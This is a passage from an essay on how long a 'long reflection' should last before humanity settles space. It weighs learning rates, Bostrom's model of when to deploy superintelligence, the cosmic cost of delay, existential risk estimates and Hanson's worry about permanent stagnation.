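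In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) finds the same difficulty in a model of AI regulation. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to limit how far development falls behind schedule, without knowing how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced AI system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without safety work. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving of the risk takes 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

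A long reflection with a fixed end would face the same problem. A 500-year reflection, for instance, would remove nine-tenths of the correctable error only if the learning rate were at least 0.46 percent a year. Gan also cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who show that when people are still learning about a technology's dangers, a limit on its pace gives the best worst-case guarantee if it adapts to what they learn. They study a different kind of learning, but their result also favors an adaptive rule over one fixed in advance.

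### Bostrom's model of AI deployment

The closest published timing model is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). It is about when to deploy AI that far surpasses human abilities, not about moral reflection. In this model, waiting makes the AI safer but doesn't improve anyone's values.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left, so roughly 2.5 percent of them die each year. He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that extends life expectancy to 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everyone. Launching at once then gives people a longer expected life than never launching, unless the chance of failure is above 97 percent.

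The more interesting question is how long to wait while safety research continues. Let p₀ be the chance that a launch today would fail, and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch, 1 in 40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1 in 1,400. Expected remaining life is greatest if the launch comes after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years. This has nearly the same form as the stopping formula for reflection. Safety progress corresponds to learning, the chance of failure to correctable error, and the ordinary death rate to *k*. The table shows some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

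| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

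This table corrects one figure in the original from 14.3 years to 31, since Bostrom's own formula gives about 31. Most of the delays are under ten years. Long delays occur when the initial risk is high and progress is slow, but not so slow that waiting achieves nothing.

The delays are short largely because the model counts only people alive now. For an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's answer is 9.4 years. If what matters is the whole future of humanity, the main loss from waiting comes from the risk of extinction from other causes, rather than from ordinary deaths. If that risk is 1 percent per century, the stopping formula gives a delay of about 60 years. The delay grows only about sixfold when the loss from waiting falls by a factor of 250, because it depends on the logarithm of that loss.

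Longer lives would have a similar effect even on Bostrom's own premise. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because most people now alive could still expect to see it. The participants in a long reflection may well have such medicine. Discounting future years of life can also lengthen the best delay. With an initial risk of 80 percent and progress of 0.1 percent a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, the best delay becomes 612 years, because discounting reduces the value of the long lives they might gain more than the value of the lives they already have.

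Bostrom also lets the rate of progress vary. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A long reflection might follow a similar pattern, with fast early gains once people are safe and have better tools for thinking, though Bostrom's model provides no evidence that moral learning works this way.

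His treatment of safety tests applies more directly. The system's initial risk is unknown and could be at any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This does better than any date set in advance, although the gains in the model are small because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Moral reflection has no obvious equivalent of a failed test, so the case for deciding as one goes is weaker there than in engineering, but it still holds if people can get any evidence about how fast they are learning.

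Leaving the date open creates a risk of endless postponement. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. People may think "not today" when the launch date arrives, and again at each new date. This can happen even if nobody is irrational. If those in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, their successors will have the same reason to wait. Competition among several rivals would probably prevent this, but a coordinated international body, which a long reflection would probably need, would be more prone to it.

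In *Full speed ahead!*, a sharp reply, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others that they matter. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of their actual preferences, including the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom says that he is examining only one moral perspective and that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally. Haggstrom's objection about future generations is strong numerically, since counting the whole future raised the result from 9 years to 60 in the example above.

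His other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but that anyone planning to build such a system should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Ending a long reflection would also commit everyone to something irreversible. If his standard is right, ending it would require the same support, even if a formula implied that the best moment to stop had already passed.

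## What physics says a year of delay costs

A civilization loses resources during each year of a long reflection, even if nothing goes wrong. Stars burn fuel it could have used later, and the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. Both losses are enormous in absolute terms but tiny as a share of what remains.

### Stars burning unused

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives a delay in settling space would prevent. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. A computer built around a star to use its energy might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain perhaps 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay prevents 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. Bostrom also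 made an estimate for people who doubt that minds can run on computers. It assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star and still gives more than 10^13 lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters far more than avoiding delay, even though the losses from delay look like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up very little of their lifetime, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion years. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use the phrase for what extinction would lose, but Bostrom's title refers to what delay loses.

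The number of lives lost to delay depends on how much of the universe one counts, so the share lost per year is more useful. A star like the sun shines for about 10 billion years. The sun is nearly halfway through, so it gives off about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light each year. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so they lose a much smaller share each year.

Even that may overstate the loss, because starlight carries away only about 0.07 percent of a typical star's mass over the star's whole life (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*). Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light. If a civilization could use that method, or a better one, the sun's unused light would be a loss of only about one part in 15 trillion of the sun's mass per year. Nobody knows how to do this on a large scale, so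 one part in 5 billion is the more cautious figure.

### Galaxies moving out of reach

The expansion of space is speeding up. A ship that left today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, but never one farther away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies.

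The region of the universe we can still reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
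|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 300 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 30,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 million |

A delay of 50 million years would lose about 1 percent of the galaxies now within reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20 percent. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach.

By the proportion argument, a year of reflection would make up for the three galaxies lost in that time if it improved the use of the rest by one part in 5 billion.

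Slower ships reach far fewer galaxies, but each year of delay loses about the same share of them. The amount of matter within reach grows with the cube of the ships' speed, so a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much as one travelling at nearly the speed of light. For the same reason, ships 1 percent faster would make up for about 160 million years of delay. This counts in favour of waiting only if the improvement would not have come without the delay.

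If the loss of galaxies were the only harm from waiting, the stopping formula would give a best length of about 1,750 years at a learning rate of 1 percent a year, about 15,000 years at 0.1 percent, and a million years at about 0.001 percent. The loss of galaxies therefore doesn't rule out any length that anyone has proposed, including MacAskill's million years. Any shorter limit needs another reason, such as the risk of catastrophe during the wait.

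Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which is now in dispute. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that a survey of almost 50 million galaxies by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) suggests dark energy is weakening. The survey team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling he was even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (Bamonti, 2026) argues that the data count against the standard history of expansion but don't show that dark energy is changing, since a different theory of gravity could also produce the history the data suggest.

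If the acceleration eventually stopped, galaxies would no longer slip permanently out of reach, and we would lose less by waiting than Ord calculated. The expansion might even reverse, causing the universe to collapse. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) tested one model of decaying dark energy and found a 93.8 percent preference for a future that may end this way. A collapse would set a deadline for using anything, but if it were 10 billion years away, a million-year reflection would use up only 0.01 percent of the remaining time.

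### Whether a colder universe is worth waiting for

Sandberg and his co-authors proposed that a civilization might gain by waiting. Under their aestivation hypothesis (aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation), advanced civilizations are lying dormant until the universe gets colder, when erasing information will take less energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Computers can avoid most erasures by using reversible operations, but they still have to correct errors and clear memory.

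The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It will cool as space expands, reaching a minimum of about 10^−30 degrees in roughly 1.4 trillion years. Each unit of energy could then power about 10^30 times as many bit erasures as it can today. The mass of the Earth could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

The multiplier is an upper limit. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic machine would run at about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Space will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and the multiplier would then be about 300 million.

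These timescales are far too long to favour a reflection of any proposed length. In a million years the background radiation will cool by only about 0.007 percent, so the gain in computation would be smaller than the 0.02 percent of galaxies lost. The civilizations in the hypothesis also expand to secure their raw materials before they go dormant, whereas people who stayed at home to reflect would lose galaxies at the usual rate. If the hypothesis is right, though, a civilization that already holds galaxies need not hurry to decide what to do with them, because the best time to use them is more than a trillion years away.

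Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the heat from erasing bits doesn't have to go into the background radiation. The universe is full of matter at different temperatures, and a heat engine running between a hot body and a colder one can power the erasures and put the resulting disorder into the colder body. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of empty space. A civilization would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up the temperature differences in it.

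The objection seems right. Sandberg and his co-authors had allowed that something other than energy could be used up to erase information, but they assumed that somebody would usually have to do work to create it. Bennett and colleagues point out that it already exists in vast quantities in nature. They also warn that both sides rely on a simplified model of the background radiation that may not hold in the real universe. If they are right, the order that stars dissipate today is a real loss, and the universe's future cooling does not offset it.

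### Losing territory to other civilizations

Ord's calculation leaves out the possibility that another civilization will take the galaxies first. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilizations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and lose it only to each other.

The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. Advanced life probably has to pass through several very unlikely steps, and the chance of completing *n* such steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available. Since most stars will far outlive the sun, most advanced life should appear much later than humanity did. Hanson and his co-authors propose that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and that after that no young civilization can appear in empty space as humanity has.

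They estimate *n* from the history of life on Earth, with 6 as their middle value, and use the date when humanity appeared to estimate how often grabby civilizations arise. These civilizations must expand at more than about half the speed of light, because otherwise people would probably see large alien territories in the sky. From these inputs, they estimate that humanity's descendants could meet another civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

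Contact during a long reflection is very unlikely. With *n* at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of contact within 19 million years is 1 percent. With a higher *n* and faster expansion, the chance reaches 1 percent within 6 million years. Both figures assume that humans start expanding soon, and contact would come later if they stayed at home.

But delay shrinks humanity's eventual territory long before anyone meets. Suppose humans who left now would meet their neighbours after *T* years. If they leave *D* years late, the neighbours keep advancing in the meantime, which reduces the radius of human territory by a share *D*/2*T* and its volume by about 3*D*/2*T*. With *T* at 200 million years, a million-year delay would lose about 0.75 percent of the territory, and with *T* at 2 billion years about 0.075 percent. These losses are roughly 4 to 40 times Ord's 0.02 percent.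 A 10,000-year delay would lose at most 0.0075 percent. This rough calculation ignores the expansion of space and treats all the neighbours as being as close as the nearest one, so it probably overstates the loss.

Adding this loss to Ord's would be a mistake, because the galaxies moving out of reach are at the far edge of the affectable universe, and if the model is right, other civilizations would have taken them anyway. Even 30 million galaxies is well under 1 percent of the 20 billion Ord counts.

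Hanson and colleagues' model is speculative, and they call it "plausibly over-simplified". *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion would be visible. If machines can spread without changing how galaxies look, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is on the way. It would also be unsafe to plan on reflecting until a rival appeared. Ord shows that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to Earth by the time light from the start of its expansion arrived.

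### Which moral views the losses matter to

The percentages above apply directly to views on which value grows in proportion to resources, such as totalism. Bostrom notes that these can include non-utilitarian views on which friendship, beauty or achievement has value, provided that a good life counts for no less because many others exist. Even on these views, the territory that other civilizations take is a complete loss only if they do nothing of value with it.

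If people valued goods just 0.01 percent less for each year they came later, a year of delay would lose 500,000 times as much value through this discount as through galaxies moving out of reach. Few moral philosophers would defend such a discount for well-being itself, but anyone who accepts one has a strong reason to keep the reflection short.

On other views, value levels off as resources grow. If it rose with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, a million-year delay would reduce it by about 0.0008 percent instead of 0.02 percent. If it reached its maximum within the Local Group, the expansion of space would not reduce it for 150 billion years. Much the same is true if what matters is knowledge or culture that a whole civilization shares, because distant galaxies will eventually lose contact with one another. People with such views could wait a very long time without losing much, as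 long as no expanding rival reached them first.

The loss from delay is different if only people now alive count. Distant galaxies matter to these people only if they live long enough to benefit from them. In 2003 Bostrom put the chance of this at 1 percent or more, because medicine might halt ageing within their lifetimes. He was less sure how much they would gain. Great wealth doesn't seem to make people today dramatically happier, though future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers. On this view, the main loss from delay is ordinary deaths, as in Bostrom's later model of AI deployment. The yearly death rate in that model is over 100 million times the yearly share of galaxies lost, and nearly everyone now alive would die before a century of waiting ended. Medicine that slowed ageing would reduce these deaths, and a ban on launches to other stars wouldn't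 have to delay that medicine.

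## Risks that accumulate while a civilization waits

A small yearly risk becomes a large one over a long enough wait. If the annual hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of a catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − e^(−hT). A hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1 percent over a century, 9.5 percent over a millennium and 63 percent over 10,000 years.

| Annual hazard | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
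|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Near certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | Near certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

To keep the total risk at 1 percent, people could accept an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 if they waited a century, but only 1 in a million if they waited 10,000 years and 1 in 100 million if they waited a million years.

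The 1 percent limit is an arbitrary but convenient standard for comparison with estimates of the actual hazard. The acceptable risk depends on how much reflection would improve the future. If reflection would double the future's value, it would be worthwhile at any total risk below 50 percent, and a 10,000-year reflection would break even at a hazard of about 1 in 14,000 a year. If it would increase that value by only a tenth, the break-even hazard would be about 1 in 100,000 a year.

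### Natural hazards

Of the risks a civilization faces while it waits, natural ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are the easiest to bound. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives a limit from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the rate is probably below that as well. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

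Nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out, and this could distort the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested by how much. If the abilities needed for science arose through a single chance step, correcting for this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. A species that survived a high risk by luck would usually have reached science quickly, so its record of survival would be short. The bias becomes severe only if reaching science had to take nearly 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

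An annual extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 adds up to just over 1 percent over 10,000 years, and a risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 11 percent. Both rates are upper limits. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year, which would reach the 1 percent ceiling over a 10,000-year reflection and 63 percent over a million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. If only an event on that scale could end humanity, a million-year wait would carry a natural risk of about 3 percent. Natural risk therefore allows a 10,000-year reflection, but a million years looks safe only on the more optimistic assumptions.

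### Human-made hazards

The limits on natural risk don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if just one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk.

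Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, nearly all of it human-made. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 550 a year. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 40 percent chance of lasting 500 years and about 1 chance in 80 million of lasting 10,000. Nobody proposes to begin a long reflection at this level of risk, which is far from existential security. To keep the total risk within the 1 percent ceiling, humanity would have to cut the annual risk about 18-fold for a reflection of a century, 1,800-fold for 10,000 years, and 180,000-fold for a million years.

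Ord's figure is a judgement, and others' judgements differ widely. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question had no end date, so the answers can't be converted into an annual hazard. A 5 percent risk means about 1 in 1,000 a year if the respondents were thinking of the next 50 years, but about 1 in 20,000 if they were thinking of the next thousand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without its time span.

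For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert gives an AI-caused catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15 percent. If AI progresses slowly, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent.

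The first set of answers implies a hazard from AI of about 0.2 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1 percent a year after that. The experts seem to expect the hazard to fall by only half, far less than a reflection of even a few centuries would need. The comparison is rough because the survey counted deaths. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves. Most disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would fall far short of that. But an AI system that took permanent control without killing many people would be an existential catastrophe, and the survey wouldn't count it.

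Track records don't settle whose estimates to trust. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave an AI catastrophe on this scale a 12 percent chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave it about 2 percent. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

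Some people reject the high estimates. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, argues that no AI system has shown that it can keep improving itself without human direction. He compares the problem to building a living cell from ordinary chemicals, which biologists have been trying to do for seventy years. Even if he is right, his argument applies only to runaway growth in machine intelligence. It gives no reason to lower estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens, nuclear war or the misuse of less autonomous AI.

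### What persistent risk does to the future's value

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, examined what happens to the value of the future if risk doesn't fall. In the simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

Thorstad disputes the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If risk is high in every century, preventing a catastrophe in this one mostly delays catastrophe for a short time. The whole future is worth only four times as much as the present century if the risk is 20 percent a century, but nearly a thousand times as much if it is 0.1 percent.

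The model also undermines the proportion argument for a long reflection, which is that the delay is short compared with the billions of years to come. A civilization that waits *D* centuries has only a (1 − *r*)^*D* chance of surviving to use what it has learned. If the centuries of reflection are worth little compared with those that follow, reflection is worthwhile only if it multiplies the value of the later centuries by more than 1/(1 − *r*)^*D*. The table shows this threshold for two lengths of reflection.

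| Risk per century | Value of the future, in present centuries | Improvement needed after 500 years | Improvement needed after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.1 times | 5 billion times |
| 1% | 99 | 1.05 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1.005 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 1.0005 times | 1.01 times |

The requirements are lower than this because life during a reflection should itself be worth a good deal. If the risk is 1 percent a century or less, a 500-year reflection needs to improve the future only slightly. At 1 percent, a 10,000-year reflection has to nearly triple the future's value, which may still be possible if MacAskill is right that the best futures are vastly better than good ones.

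Persistent risk does more damage if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, as they might be for a civilization spreading through space. If all centuries have equal value, a future with 0.1 percent risk per century is worth about 250 times as much as one with 20 percent risk. The ratio rises to about 50,000 if a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed.

Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid this result is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon become very low. A long reflection depends on the same hypothesis. If the risk stayed at 20 percent a century, humanity would have a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten.

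Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a drop in existential risk inconclusive. One is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of theirs does now. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety when the rest of the world shares the benefit.

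These objections show that a drop in risk isn't guaranteed, but not that risk will stay high. As Ord notes in *What is existential security*, people may eventually run out of new dangerous technologies to invent. Once that happens, Thorstad's point that more technology means more danger will no longer apply, though nobody knows when that will be.

### Risk budgets and falling hazards

Ord recommends that humanity set a strict risk budget for its entire future and treat it as a nonrenewable resource. If the annual risk is constant, it would have to be no more than about 10^−17 to keep the total chance of catastrophe within 0.1 percent until the last stars die in roughly 10^14 years. Ord's estimate of natural risk alone is 100 billion times higher. A civilization that insisted on meeting that standard before starting its long reflection might never start.

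A risk budget that covers only the reflection is much easier to meet. With a budget of 1 percent and a hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year, people could reflect for 1,000 years. If someone invented a cheap new weapon after 500 years and the hazard rose to 1 in 10,000 a year, the remaining half of the budget would last only another 50 years, so people would have to eliminate the weapon or finish early.

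A risk budget is an imperfect rule for deciding when to end the reflection, because danger that people have already survived is no longer a reason to stop. The decision at any moment should depend on whether another year's learning is worth another year's risk. A budget makes more sense as a limit on each generation, which might otherwise take slightly too much risk and leave the consequences to the next.

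People would also find it hard to tell how much risk they faced each year. They could apply the method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues to their own survival record, but surviving for 1,000 years would only suggest that the annual risk was below about 1 in 430. To have the same confidence that it was below 1 in a million, they would need to have survived for 2.3 million years. In practice, they would have to judge the risk from near misses and what they knew about each danger, much as people do now.

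Less risk accumulates over a long wait if the risk per century keeps falling. In Ord's illustration, the risk starts at 1 percent a century and falls by a tenth every century. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6 percent in the first 1,000 years, 9.5 percent in the first 10,000, and about 3 in a million for all the time after that. If people could achieve this decline, extending a reflection from 10,000 years to a million would add almost no risk, and the risk would matter mainly for deciding when to start.

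Ord thinks lowering the risk over time may be less demanding than it sounds. The risk would fall even if each generation made the same effort, because a good institution or a better understanding of a danger keeps protecting people for centuries. But if institutions decay or people forget why they built them, each generation will have to spend part of its effort replacing what it has lost, and the risk may level off.

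### Risks that waiting creates

Reflection doesn't change the yearly chance of an asteroid strike, but it leaves people exposed for longer to the extent that going to the stars would have protected them. Thorstad argues that settling other planets would greatly reduce natural risks but do little, at first, about human-made ones. Colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth, and people capable of releasing a pathogen that killed everyone on Earth could probably spread it to the rest of the solar system. Settlements many light years apart would be safer because they might have years of warning, but they are millennia away.

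If that is right, the extra hazard from staying at home is close to the natural rate for the first few thousand years. At Ord's figure for that rate, 1 in a million a year, the stopping formula gives a best length of about 900 years if people learn at 1 percent a year and about 6,700 years if they learn at 0.1 percent, so exposure alone is a weak reason to hurry.

The reflection itself would create or worsen other dangers. Larks worries in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that deliberation without growth would lose touch with reality. Another danger is political upheaval among people who have agreed not to use a dangerous technology within their reach. Movements like China's Cultural Revolution usually end on their own, but one that began during a reflection might do something permanent first.

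Hanson's 2021 attack on the idea concerns the most serious danger of this kind. He begins by arguing that ordinary choices add up to changes that are very hard to undo. For example, nobody voted to rebuild cities around the car, and few cities could now afford to reverse the process. Hanson thinks any authority able to prevent such changes for centuries would count as a "world government".

He then argues that people living under such a government would grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group who liked things as they were could block every attempt to end it. The period meant to keep humanity's options open could then last forever. Felix Stocker had made a similar point the year before, asking why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years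 would ever want to stop.

This would be a form of lock-in, so it belongs in the annual hazard, but it may differ from the other parts by growing over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of the regime becoming permanent starts at 1 in 100,000 a year and doubles every century as people forget the alternative. The total chance is then 3 percent after 500 years and 64 percent after 1,000. A hazard that grows like this limits a reflection to centuries, however safe it is at the start.

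The political hazard merits some concern even without a world government. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, but an authoritarian world government would have no free neighbours to press it to change or to shelter its critics.

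### Replies to Hanson

The best reply is to ban only a few named acts, which takes much less control than he supposes. Ord also worries that a world run as one big country could lead to global totalitarianism, and he favours only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

Hanson answers this kind of reply by arguing that whether a change is irreversible depends on how much sacrifice and coordination people will accept to reverse it. If they will accept enough, nothing short of extinction is irreversible. That is true of most social change, but not of a probe that has left for another galaxy at close to the speed of light. There is therefore at least one physically irreversible step that people could ban without controlling the rest of life, although they would still have to watch everyone capable of launching a probe. Under this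 narrower ban, customs and values would drift during the reflection, possibly for the worse, and the people who finally made the decision might be poor judges of it.

Some of Hanson's critics argue that the alternatives to a long reflection are worse, such as extinction by AI or competition so fierce that it strips out most of what people now value. Hanson disagrees about the second. He would prefer the future economy of software copies of human brains that he has described, without constraints, to a reflection that never ended. Extinction by AI isn't a fair comparison, because a long reflection is supposed to start only after people have dealt with that danger. The real alternative is a secure civilization that goes ahead without reflecting for long. Whether that is worse than a small chance of permanent stagnation depends on how much people would have learned by reflecting longer.

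Another reply is that people cope well with a static world, since societies changed very slowly for most of human history. This answers the complaint that a reflection would be unbearable, but it makes Hanson's main fear more plausible, because people are less likely to end stasis if they are comfortable with it.

Ord suggests protecting options with delays and large majorities, as constitutions do. That works well against rash decisions, but it also gives a veto to the minority Hanson has in mind. People could reduce the problem by requiring a large majority to extend the restrictions rather than to lift them, or by setting a deadline. Either would make it easier to act too soon. Hanson's argument seems strong against a reflection that controls most social change and ends only by consensus, but much weaker against one that bans only a few things and that no minority can prolong.

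### Whether people can become safe without deciding first

Hanson and Stocker raise a circularity objection, that becoming safe would itself require irreversible choices, and several of the proposed routes to safety support it. One is to settle other star systems, which a long reflection forbids. Another, which Thorstad mentions but doesn't assess, is to put civilization under a single authority, made possible by advanced AI, that could manage existential risks. If people could not later remove that authority, they would have decided who rules before asking what is valuable.

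Even protection against asteroids carries a risk, because the technology that deflects an asteroid away from Earth could also direct one toward it. Thorstad reports that Ord and others think research on it would be a bad idea for that reason. People would need an authority they could trust with the technology before they could use it safely.

Ord accepts that locking in constraints is in tension with keeping options open. He argues that a few constraints can still leave humanity with more options overall, because an existential catastrophe would remove nearly all of them. He also suggests that even a commitment to avoid existential risk should be very hard, but not impossible, to overturn. This is a good answer if the safeguards are modest, like laboratory inspections, which settle almost nothing about how humanity should use the universe.

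People may eventually repeal any safeguard that they are free to repeal. Suppose a treaty keeps the risk of catastrophe low, and governments have a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning it each year. The treaty has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, a 37 percent chance of lasting a millennium, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. People could renew or replace it after a lapse, but the risk would be high until they did. For a reflection of a century or two, they could probably rely on agreements that later generations remain free to change. For 10,000 years, they would need institutions so durable that creating them would be one of the largest irreversible choices anyone had ever made.

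## How fast moral views have changed

Whether those risks are worth taking depends on how quickly people would learn. The most direct evidence is how moral opinion has changed. But a change counts as learning only if it removes error, and people disagree about what a moral error is.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a society learns when its views move closer to the truth. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, but many still think moral views can be mistaken. On one common account, a person's view is mistaken if they would give it up after learning the relevant facts and hearing the best objections. The two standards often agree. Many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the abilities of the people they enslaved, and correcting those beliefs counts as learning by either standard. But if a slaveholder knew all the facts,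 had heard every objection and still saw nothing wrong with slavery, only a realist could say he had more to learn.

### The abolition of slavery

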